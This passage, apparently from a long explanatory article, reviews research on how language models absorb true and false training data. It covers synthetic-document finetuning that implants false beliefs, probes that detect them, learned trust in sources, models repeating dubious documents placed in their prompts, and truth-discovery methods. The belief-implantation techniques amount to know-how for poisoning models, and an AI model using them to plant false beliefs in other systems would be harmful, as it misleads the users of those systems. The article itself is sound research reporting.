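They then tested whether the models used the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. For example, a model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The finetuned and prompted models generally gave answers that fitted the false claims, while the edited models mostly didn't. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic science or history.

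Training on paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as training on varied documents when researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well in these indirect tests, which asked about its consequences. Models therefore applied a claim more widely when the training text also described what else would be different if it were true, as text about a coherent alternative world does.

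### How well the claims survive a challenge

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims into four groups by how plausible they were to begin with. They also trained a probe on the models' internal states to distinguish the implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Probe trained to find a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually survived | Found none |
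| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually survived | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually survived | Found a difference |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often failed | Found a difference |

The claims about later events are a weak test because the researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The false versions, in which these events never happened, were often more plausible, and even the original model tended to favour them.

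Researchers challenged the model by telling it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, by asking it to criticise a text containing the claim, or by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but finetuned models mostly kept to it and sometimes defended it with details from the invented world. Longer reasoning made little difference. A finetuned Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, showed no consistent fall in its acceptance of the false claims as its reasoning grew to about 1,200 tokens. Beyond that length it mostly repeated itself.

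The internal evidence depends on the kind of probe. Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary probe on general true and false statements. It usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most obvious falsehoods. But it gave the same result for prompted models, which often abandoned their claims when challenged. An ordinary probe classifying a claim as true is therefore poor evidence that the model will keep that claim when challenged.

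The stricter probe in the table was designed to distinguish false claims from true ones. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true claims made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising synthetic material, but it still identified most of the falsehoods. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model rejected them, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected a trace of that.

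*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used another method to read falsity from a model's internal states. For a model finetuned on one false claim, the falsity reading was 0.006 for that claim but 0.324 for false claims implanted in other models. The finetuning had changed how the model represented one claim without making it treat falsehoods in general as true. The paper also placed 80 false claims in a tagged part of the prompt and tested whether models would keep them when challenged. After two rebuttals, the models the researchers had trained still held the claim in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

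### Does prior knowledge act as a set of cross-checks?

If a model's existing knowledge served as a check on new claims, claims that contradicted more of it would be harder to implant. The results by plausibility fit this idea. An inverse-cube law conflicts with physics texts on orbits and the length of the year, while a false claim about a golfer's decision conflicts with little except reports of that decision. Obvious falsehoods also needed more documents. The more plausible claims took hold after 2,000 to 10,000, but acceptance of the obvious ones kept rising beyond that. Acceptance of one obvious falsehood fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers trained on 2,000 documents repeated many times instead of 40,000 different ones.

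But people also write more often about facts with many connections. Training text probably states the inverse-square law many more times than it mentions Dustin Johnson's contract, and frequency alone might protect the law. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the best predictor of success was the probability that the original model already gave the false answer, which explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Both repetition of the true fact and conflict with other knowledge could lower that probability, so the predictor can't separate their effects. A better test would compare two facts that the original training text states equally often, one with many consequences and one with few.

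The models also didn't always use knowledge that contradicted an implanted claim. The model trained on the inverse-cube law applied it when solving physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so the finetuning had evidently left some of the true physics in place. In the experiments on longer reasoning, at most about 10% of answers switched between the false and true versions partway through. The switches were usually toward the truth when the falsehood was obvious, as one would expect if reasoning had exposed a contradiction, but usually toward the falsehood when the claim was more plausible.

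An informal experiment measured how related beliefs changed in smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The experimenter finetuned the models on documents about three false claims and used a probe to estimate how probable each model found various statements. For each claim, 20 of the statements would be more likely if the claim were true. For example, if a new dwarf planet had been discovered, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula. The table gives the changes in estimated probability, on a scale from 0 to 1.

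| False claim | Claim itself, 3 billion | Related statements, 3 billion | Claim itself, 8 billion | Related statements, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| New dwarf planet found in 2024 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The smaller model's probability estimates for related statements always moved in the expected direction, but the larger model's did so for only one claim out of three. The result for baking resembles the single changed distance on the road. The 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge of the consequences did not prevent it from coming to rate the false instructions as much more probable, and its estimates for those consequences hardly moved.

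Related beliefs that started out confident, near 0 or 1, shifted more than those near the middle, though a belief near 0 has more room to rise. The sets of statements were small, and the smaller model also changed its estimates for unrelated statements, so some of the apparent spread to related beliefs may be imprecision.

On this evidence, a model can use its existing knowledge to recognise a false claim, especially when a question asks for criticism, but that knowledge doesn't reliably stop it from learning the claim. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that acceptance stayed level or rose with model size. They suggest that larger models generalise better from the same amount of finetuning text.

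### Documents labelled false

A document can contradict its own claims even more directly by stating that they are false. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was written to make language models believe something false. In another version, a longer preamble listed exactly which parts were untrue. A third described the text as "a fake document from Makebelievistan". All three reduced acceptance of obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the notice and the documents as false.

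The training objective explains part of this. The notice doesn't alter the sentences below it, so a model can predict them well only by giving the false claim a high probability. The model could learn to restrict that high probability to text that follows a notice, but no training document shows what to say about the claim when the notice is missing.

One kind of label did work, an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with this instruction. When they removed it for testing, the model no longer accepted the claims. The false answers were as common in training as before, so the objective alone can't explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model already had a separate way of answering when playing a role, and that the training changed only that. The instruction was much less effective at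 the top of a document than at the start of a conversation.

Other wordings may work better than a plain denial. After reading *Negation Neglect*, a 2026 paper on the problem, LessWrong user gabeorosan ran informal finetuning experiments. As in the paper, stating that a document was false had little effect. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or adding a credible expert's statement that it was false, significantly reduced acceptance of its claims, even when the labels were about the same length. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person's experiments. gabeorosan's explanation is that models have often seen fiction and expert corrections in ordinary text, and have therefore learned how much weight to give the claims that come with them.

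## What a model learns about who is reliable

An article that gets one fact wrong is more likely than average to get another wrong, even an unrelated one, because the same person wrote both. Krestnikov's corpora don't offer this clue to reliability, since each solution stands alone and has no named author. Other researchers have built corpora that do, to test whether language models learn which sources to rely on.

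### What one statement reveals about the next

Each text in the toy corpus of Ravfogel and colleagues gives two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the program draws both at random from a list of N attributes. The only clue to whether the second attribute is correct is whether the first one is.

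Suppose that N is 512 and that half of the texts are true. If a model has memorised the correct attributes but doesn't use whether the first one in a text was correct, its best prediction for the second gives the correct attribute a probability of about 1/2 and spreads the other half over the whole list. Its loss on the second attribute is then 1 bit in a true text (−log₂ 1/2) and 10 bits in a false one (−log₂ 1/1,024), an average of 5.5 bits. A model that correctly identifies each text as true or false has a loss of 0 bits in a true text and 9 bits (log₂ 512) in a false one. This averages 4.5 bits, which is 1 bit lower.

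For other values of ρ and a long list of attributes, the average costs are approximately

without the knowledge: −ρ log₂ ρ + (1 − ρ)[log₂ N − log₂(1 − ρ)]

with the knowledge: (1 − ρ) log₂ N

Both models incur the log₂ N term for the random attributes in false texts. Subtracting it leaves −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ), the entropy H(ρ), which also measures how much a liar's answer reveals. The reduction is largest at ρ = 1/2, where it is 1 bit. It is only 0.08 bits when 99% of texts are true, as in the main runs by Ravfogel and colleagues.

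The corpus doesn't label texts as true or false, but a text's first attribute is strong evidence of which it is. If that attribute is wrong, the text must be false. If it is correct, the odds that the text is true are Nρ/(1 − ρ) to 1, or 512 to 1 in the example.

A model can use this clue only if it has already learned which attribute is correct. In this corpus it can learn that from frequency, because the false attributes are random and rarely repeat. If the false texts instead gave each subject one fixed wrong attribute, sorting the texts into two groups would still save H(ρ) bits, so training would favour this just as strongly. But if the groups were equally large, the corpus would contain no evidence of which one was true, as with the two mirror solutions for the accuracies of several sources.

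Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether false statements cluster in real text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged the factuality of each event mentioned. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite judgment, 2.09% were marked false. If these were scattered independently, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice that.

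This may be weaker evidence than it appears. Such annotation usually records whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate article that says "The minister did not resign" could then be counted as containing a false event, and the clustering might show only that some articles contain more denials than others.

### Learning the facts before the clue

Ravfogel and colleagues' small models learned in two phases. In the first 1,000 training batches, they memorised the correct attributes and gave them a probability of nearly 1 even in false texts. Only after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million examples, did they abruptly begin to distinguish true texts from false ones. A model can't notice that an attribute is wrong before it has learned the right one, which explains the order of the phases but not the long delay between them. The delay was longer when false texts were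 rarer. The models still learned the distinction when only one text in a thousand was false, but not when all the texts were true.

A simplified one-layer model shows how a model can distinguish true statements from false ones. It adds the lists of numbers that represent the subject and the attribute. If the attribute is correct, parts of the two lists cancel, which makes the sum smaller. The model then rescales every sum to the same size, which magnifies what remains of a small sum, including the prediction for the second attribute. The model therefore predicts the second attribute more confidently after a true statement than after a false one.

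Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect large models to use exactly this mechanism, but they found that the internal difference between true and false sentences does affect predictions in Llama 3 8B. Shifting the model's internal states towards those typical of true sentences tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even when the preceding sentences were false.

### Authors who share a habit of truthfulness

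In 2023, Joshi and colleagues tested a related idea with equations written by simulated authors. Each equation applies an invented operator to two numbers between 1 and 100. Every operator has two meanings, for example addition and subtraction, so an equation with 3 and 2 might end in 5 or 1. The program picks one meaning at random to be the true one. A truthful author uses the true meaning of each operator with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and an untruthful author does so with a probability between 0 and 0.2.

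The program chooses the true meaning at random, so true answers are on average no simpler than false ones and differ from them only in who gives them.

One experiment had four authors and between 8 and 20 operators. In the main corpus, two authors were truthful about every operator and two about none. In the comparison corpus, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so the true meanings still appeared but no author was truthful in general. The researchers trained small models from scratch on each corpus. They then trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether a model's next answer would be true, and tested it on the other half. The probe did better on models trained on the main corpus at every number of operators, and its results on the comparison models varied more from run to run.

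The other experiment tested whether a model would extend an author's habits to a new operator. It used seven authors and four operators. For four of the authors, the training text left out equations with the fourth operator. The table shows the corpus that had a truthful group.

| Author | First three operators | Fourth operator in training | Model's answers for the author on the fourth operator |
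|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Mostly true | Mostly true | Not tested |
| C | Mostly false | Mostly false | Not tested |
| D | Mostly false | Left out | Mostly false |
| E and F | Mixed | Left out | Varied widely between runs |
| G | Mostly true | Left out | Mostly true |

The model therefore predicted that a truthful author would also be truthful about an operator it had never seen that author use. In the comparison corpus, A, B and C were each truthful about only two of the four operators, with little overlap. With this corpus, the model's answers followed no clear pattern, and for G, the most truthful author, it favoured the false answer. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the author most similar to G in the training data, who was untruthful about the fourth operator.

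The same explanation covers the successful case, where the authors most similar to G were truthful about everything. The model may simply have predicted each author's answers from those of similar authors. This method gives true answers only if people who are right about one subject tend to be right about others.

Joshi and colleagues' probes found both the true and the false answer in the model's internal states, so they suggest that the model computes both and then outputs the one that fits the author. If large models work this way, later training could make them more truthful by changing which answer they output, without teaching them new facts.

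One experiment used Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. Finetuning on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, as judged by another language model. Finetuning on false answers lowered it from the same 39% to 10%. When people judged the answers, finetuning on true answers raised the share from 32% to 58%.

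The gain on TruthfulQA did not clearly carry over to other questions. On a separate collection of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Finetuning on false answers, however, lowered it to 31%. Part of the gain might come from the model learning to contradict the question, since "no" is often the correct answer on TruthfulQA.

### Sources that have been right before

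A source's record might also affect how much a model learns from that source's next statement. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) uses random six-character strings as "sources" and replaces the names of famous people with aliases. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the source tag, "xyz" is the alias and "Cleopatra" is the name.

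In the first stage, the researchers finetuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, so if one identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed with the answers, so if one identified an alias as Socrates, the answers about that alias described someone else.

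The second stage contained only new definitions, with new aliases and names. When the researchers then asked questions about these aliases, the model's answers matched the definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the unreliable one. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. The second stage had no questions to answer, and the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well, so nothing in that stage rewarded treating the tags differently. The difference must have come from what the model learned about the tags in the first stage.

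A strong record could even outweigh direct evidence. In another version, definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers 95% of the time, and those with the unreliable tag agreed 5% of the time. When asked whom an alias stood for, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct definitions with the unreliable one, even though answers in the training data contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the correct ones.

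One result doesn't fit a simple account of learned trust. In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave some of the new definitions a tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. The researchers have no explanation for this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined both stages into one. The two-stage experiment is therefore better evidence that a bad record lowers a model's use of a source than that a good record raises it.

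The model apparently didn't look up a definition's source when it answered. A probe on its internal states could not detect which tag had come with an alias's definition, at least when the tag came first, as in the main experiment. The tag may instead affect how the model learns from the definition. Even before the second stage began, the adjustments that training would make for a definition were closer to those for the matching answers when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. Training on reliably tagged definitions would therefore also tend to improve the model's answers. The researchers consider this only part of the explanation.

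The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found a weak effect in a small model they trained from scratch to work with numbers instead of famous people, so the effect does not depend on knowledge from ordinary text.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran a simpler test of the same idea. Their training text described 60 fictional chatbots, and two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about what each one did. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included descriptions without a source, each of which matched one of the two accounts. The researchers finetuned the largest GPT-3 model on this text and asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the conflicting accounts.

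When the descriptions without a source always matched TechNews, the model gave TechNews's answer for 98% of the test chatbots. It did so for 100% when the descriptions matched nine times in ten, 92% when they matched three times in four, and 60% when they matched half the time.

A model that always writes its most probable answer would repeat an account with a 75% probability every time, so the 92% figure does not mean that the model trusted TechNews too much. The test also covered only what the model recalled. Early attempts to get a model to act as a chatbot by following the more reliable source were inconclusive.

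In both studies, a reliable source is one that agrees with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked sources against the question-and-answer pairs, and Berglund and colleagues checked them against the descriptions that named no source. The chatbots in the Berglund study are fictional, so the news sources could be right or wrong about them only in this sense. If the descriptions without a source had matched BusinessNews instead, BusinessNews would have become the reliable source.

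### Conflicting biographies

Real sources rarely come with a random tag, but they differ in style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 fictional people two conflicting sets of personal details and wrote each set in a different style. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on both sets equally often, then measured which version of each detail the model assigned a higher probability. If style had no effect, each style's version would be the more probable one 50% of the time.

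| Version the model could prefer | Conflicting version | How often the model preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper style | Novel style | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel style | 61.8% |
| Newspaper style | Social media style | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper style | Scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so the model wasn't merely matching their style. In the Pythia family, larger models had a stronger preference for newspaper style over social media style.

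Li and colleagues suggest that models learn during their original training that formal text agrees with other text more often. To test this, they created a preference from scratch. They began some biographies with the names of newspapers from one invented group, and the conflicting biographies with names from another. For some of the people described, they added neutral biographies that supported one group's version. The rest had only one biography from each group.

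The model showed almost no preference on the remaining people when the extra biographies supported both groups equally, but when most of them supported one group, it came to prefer that group's version for the remaining people too. Li and colleagues also report that they could cancel or even reverse a model's existing preferences this way. A preference for formal text therefore helps a model find the truth only if formal text is usually accurate and other text usually agrees with it. If an unreliable group's version were more common, the same process would lead the model to prefer that version.

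In 2026, *Where Knowledge Collides* examined how models internally represent conflicting biographies when neither version has a source. It compared each model with a copy trained on the clean corpus. Confidence in an answer rose at a similar rate in both models through most of their layers, the successive stages of computation. In the last few layers, it fell, but only in the model trained on conflicting biographies. In GPT-2 XL, this drop began at layer 40 of 48.

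The researchers also replaced the output of part of one late layer with that of the conflict-free copy. In the best layer for each model, this switched the answer to the copy's version in 21% to 67% of the synthetic cases tested, but in only 14% to 43% of cases based on real conflicts. Models may therefore handle disagreements in ordinary text differently from those in invented biographies, which is a reason for caution about all the experiments with fictional people.

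### Which sources a model remembers

A source label can also help a model remember useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on fictional biographies mixed with seven times as much "junk". The models saw each useful fact 100 times. The junk reduced the useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20.

The researchers then put the same special token at the start of every useful text, as one might put "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia. This cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, although they gave the model no explanation of the token. More repetition also helped, reducing the loss without the token to a factor of 1.3 when the models saw each useful fact 1,000 times.

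The junk text was biographies of other random people, and it was as true as the useful text. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, the usefulness of text in this experiment depends on how often the same person reappears in it, not on whether it agrees with other statements. Allen-Zhu and Li thus show that a model can learn which domain is worth remembering, but a website that kept repeating the same false claims would also count as useful.

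### Recognising a dubious source and still repeating it

A model may be able to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones but fail to use this knowledge. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) put documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters into a model's prompt. Each document had the web address and style of a particular source, ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to 4chan and a fan fiction site.

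In one task, each model received a single untrustworthy document that answered a factual question, along with 15 irrelevant pages. Its instructions were to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer that it didn't know if it had no reliable information. Every model tested repeated the dubious claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always. Yet all of them could identify the better sources when asked.

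The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, for example when an encyclopedia gave an agency's budget as $11 billion and a piece of fan fiction gave it as $9.5 billion. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that the models recognise differences in quality but have trouble not copying the text they are given. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did better on every task. Larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family.

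The models in this test, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-5 still had the problem when Shah and Ozgur tested it with a false search result.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested the models on pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a website that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable, and inserted a small contradiction into each pair. The models generally did worse on these than on the synthetic documents. The real articles resemble each other more in style, so the models may have relied partly on style to distinguish reliable from unreliable sources in the synthetic documents.

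## When unreliable sources outnumber reliable ones

When most statements about a subject are false, the sources may have made separate mistakes, followed the same wrong rule, or copied the same mistaken source. The chance of recovering the truth can differ greatly between these cases, even when the proportion of false statements is the same.

### What happens as errors become more common

On the main corpus, Krestnikov paired each correct solution with one, two or four random errors. The models had 86 million parameters, and each condition had two seeds. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 1/2, 1/3 or 1/5 of the probability.

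| Random errors per correct solution | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null value | 50% | 33.3% | 20% |
| Aggregate share | 56.3% | 44.9% | 36.1% |
| Points above the null value | 6.3 | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| Aggregate share, equal length | 57.3% | 40.9% | 31.4% |
| Points above the null value, equal length | 7.3 | 7.6 | 11.4 |

With four errors per problem, the false solutions together got almost two thirds of the probability. The correct solution still got more than its frequency alone would predict, and this gap widened as errors became more common. The preference for truth may grow with noise, but a constant preference could also widen the gap, because a lower predicted share leaves more room above it.

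Suppose a model always gives 14% of its probability to the correct solution and divides the other 86% according to the frequencies in its training text. The correct solution's total share would be 57.0% with one error, 42.7% with two and 31.2% with four. These figures are 7.0, 9.3 and 11.2 points above the null values, close to the equal-length results, although the model's preference for the correct solution never changes.

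The preference increases if it is instead defined relative to frequency copying. By that measure, the models multiplied the odds of the correct solution by 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8 in the equal-length results. But the figure for four errors comes from two models whose shares were 4.4 points apart. The corpus with four errors per problem is also two and a half times as large as the one with one error, so if training took the same number of steps, its models saw each solution less often. Krestnikov concludes only that the preference doesn't shrink as errors become more common.

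When most solutions in the standard corpus contain random errors, the only scores available are pair accuracies for the smallest models. These were 63.8% with 80% of solutions wrong (one seed) and 59.9% with 90% wrong. The null value depends on the mix of problems because, when 90% of solutions are wrong, a correct answer at 10% is more common than any one of 20 equally common errors (4.5% each) but less common than any one of four (22.5% each).

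A majority that follows one wrong rule is much more damaging. The table shows how often the smallest models ranked the false solution above the correct one.

| Solutions that follow the wrong rule | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the model preferred the false solution | 52.8% | 72.2% | 85.3% | 90.4% |

The second row counts rankings rather than giving probabilities. A model that copied frequencies perfectly would prefer the false solution in every pair once most solutions were false. Real models estimate the frequencies imperfectly, but their errors reverse fewer rankings as the majority grows. The results therefore fit a model that follows the majority, with no sign of resistance to the false rule. They can't be compared directly with the aggregate shares for random errors, which come from larger models and a different corpus.

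### Why independent sources make voting work

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, describes when a majority vote is reliable. Suppose several sources answer a yes/no question independently, and each is right with the same probability. Adding sources brings the accuracy of the vote closer to 100% if that probability is above one half, and closer to zero if it is below.

| Number of independent sources | Vote is right if each source is right 60% of the time | Vote is right if each source is right 40% of the time |
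|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When a question has many possible answers, a vote among sources that are usually wrong can still be correct, because scattered errors rarely agree. In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) call a source "good" if it is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. If all the sources are good, independent and equally accurate, each additional source that supports an answer is evidence for it.

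Copying removes this advantage. If 100 sources copy one source that is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among all 101 is right 60% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if they were independent. A few copiers can be enough. If five sources are each right 60% of the time and two of them copy a third, those three always form a majority, so the vote is right 60% of the time instead of 68%.

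### How two copiers create a majority

Dong and colleagues give an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 lists all five employers correctly. Sources 4 and 5 copy source 3, and source 5 adds an error. In the table, MSR is Microsoft Research.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Vote of sources 1 to 3 | Vote of all five |
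|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft | MIT | MIT |
| DeWitt | MSR | MSR | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | MSR | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | Tie | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington | Google | Washington |

A vote among sources 1 to 3 is right about four researchers and tied on Carey. Adding the two copiers makes the vote wrong about three of the five.

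Giving more weight to accurate sources can break the tie. If A is a source's accuracy and n is the number of possible false answers, the source multiplies the weight of its answer by

nA / (1 − A)

Suppose n is 5 and sources 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies of 97%, 60% and 40%. UC Irvine then has a weight of 162, AT&T 7.5 and BEA 3.3, while each of the three answers that nobody gave has a weight of 1. The probability that Carey works at UC Irvine is 162 / (162 + 7.5 + 3.3 + 3), or 92%. An accurate source can also outvote a majority, since two independent sources with 40% accuracy have a combined weight of only 11, compared with 162 for source 1.

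But a method usually has to estimate each source's accuracy from the same data. If it starts with a vote of all five sources, source 3 agrees with the winning answer every time, and source 1, which is always right, agrees only twice. Weighting the sources by these estimates would strengthen the wrong answers.

Even when sources don't copy one another, the data may not show that a minority of them is accurate. In an example from Li and colleagues' survey of truth discovery, though, the method does choose the minority's correct answer. Three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians, and Source 2 is right about all six. It lists Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii while the other two list Kenya, and truth discovery chooses Hawaii.

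However, the answers in that example don't favour source 2 over source 3. Sources 2 and 3 each agree with source 1 once and with each other three times, and all three sources disagree about Gandhi. A method that started by treating the sources alike could just as well conclude that source 3 was always right, and therefore that Obama was born in Kenya and George Washington in Maryland. It would need more answers or outside knowledge to choose source 2.

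### Why shared mistakes reveal copying

Independent sources often agree on the true answer, but they rarely agree on a false one when many false answers are possible. If two independent sources have accuracies A₁ and A₂, and there are n equally likely false answers, both give the true answer with probability A₁A₂ and the same false answer with probability (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n.

The table assumes that both sources are right 60% of the time, that there are ten possible false answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers.

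| Answers from two sources | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 36% | 55.2% | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| Same false answer | 1.6% | 32.3% | Multiplied by 20 |
| Different answers | 62.4% | 12.5% | Divided by 5 |

In the example of the computer scientists, sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two, which reduces the odds of copying to about a seventh of what they were. Sources 3 and 5 share one true answer and three false ones, and differ on one. This multiplies the odds by about 2,500, even though they share only one more answer than sources 1 and 2 do.

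Dong and colleagues count only the fraction of a copier's vote that is probably independent, since the copier may have checked some answers or added its own. If copying among sources 3, 4 and 5 is almost certain, source 4 counts as 0.2 of a vote and source 5 as 0.04. Google then beats Washington by about 2 votes to 1.24. But BEA still beats UC Irvine as Carey's employer, by 1.24 votes to 1, so the method also has to take the sources' accuracy into account.

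They tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. A simple vote gave the correct list for 71% of those 100 books. Accounting for the bookstores' accuracy raised this to 79%, accounting for copying raised it to 83%, and accounting for both raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten most widely copied bookstores was right for 58%, so being copied often did not indicate reliability.

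Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, object to tests of this kind because the sample with known answers is usually less than a tenth of the data. The 16-point gain over a simple vote is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 4-point gain from adding accuracy to copy detection could be due to chance. Waguih and Berti-Équille compared 12 methods and found that none was consistently the most accurate.

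### When the majority agrees on a false world

Copy detection depends on knowing which shared answers are false, but a method can only estimate this. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the true answers, the sources' accuracy and the copying between sources together, over repeated rounds. They allow for copying from the start because a source's widely copied answers could otherwise win the first vote. The source and its copiers would then appear to share only true answers, which is weak evidence of copying.

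This method can fail when most sources repeat the same internally consistent falsehood. Suppose ten websites list distances between the towns on the four-town road. Three correctly place town C at kilometre 50. The other seven place it at kilometre 60 and recompute all its distances to match, so their figures pass every cross-check.

If the method starts by assuming that C is at kilometre 50, the seven websites look like copiers because they share false distances. If it starts with kilometre 60, the three truthful websites look like copiers for the same reason, so either assumption produces evidence that supports it. Kilometre 60 also requires less copying, since only two of the three truthful websites would have to be copiers, while kilometre 50 requires six of the other seven to be. A method that assigns copying a low probability would therefore tend to choose the majority's false account.

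The seven websites could have applied the same wrong rule independently, without copying anything. This would violate the method's assumption that independent errors spread evenly over the false answers, and the method might then wrongly classify the shared rule as copying. If the method already had the right distances, this error would do little harm, since it would only reduce the weight of false answers. But it doesn't help determine which distances are right.

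The method also requires knowing which source made each statement. A language model could use it only if the training text contained source labels, or differences in style that distinguished the sources.

### What a trusted minority makes possible

A learner can make use of mostly false data if it is allowed to give several answers. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study data in which a fraction α comes from the distribution of interest. They assume nothing about the rest, which an adversary may have chosen to mislead the learner.

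When α is one half, the false data could look exactly like the real data shifted by some large amount, and a learner could not tell from the data which half was real. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of answers instead of a single answer, and at least one of them must be approximately right.

Suppose α is 0.2 and the data consist of 1,000 measurements of the distance from A to C. The 200 real ones cluster around 50 km, and an adversary chooses the other 800, which it could split into four clusters of 200 around 60, 70, 80 and 90 km. The learner then has no reason to prefer any of the five clusters, but it can list all five centres. The adversary can't add a sixth cluster of that size, because 1/α is 5.

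The adversary could also put all 800 false measurements around 60 km. The learner would then list both 50 and 60 km. The larger cluster wouldn't deserve more trust, because the learner assumes nothing about the false data. False measurements very close to 50 km would be hard to separate from the real ones, but they would do little harm.

Charikar and colleagues prove that efficient algorithms can produce such lists for a range of problems, although a list may have more than 1/α entries. For estimating an average, their error bound grows roughly as σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the real data. At α = 0.2 this is 2.2σ, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The much stricter limit that Kearns and Li proved for adversarial errors applies to a learner that must give a single answer.

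The learner needs a small amount of verified data to choose from the list, a setting that Charikar and colleagues call the semi-verified model. Each verified data point is an anchor, a statement known to be true from evidence outside the corpus. In the example, one reliable measurement near 50 km would be enough. The number of verified points needed to choose among m answers grows only as log m. If each point rules out about half of the remaining answers, three points are enough for a list of five.

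If three verified points would be enough to find the answer, a learner that has none can draw random groups of three from the untrusted data and work out an answer from each. At α = 0.2, all three points are correct in one group out of 125 on average, since 0.2³ = 0.008. A few hundred groups will probably include a correct one, but the learner won't know which it is.

An anchor helps only if the listed answers disagree about it. On the four-town road, half of the distances involve C, so a randomly chosen verified distance has a 50% chance of showing whether C has moved. On a road with 100 towns, only 2% of distances involve C, so the learner would need about 150 randomly chosen anchors for a 95% chance that at least one involves C. A single anchor would be enough if it were chosen because it involves C.

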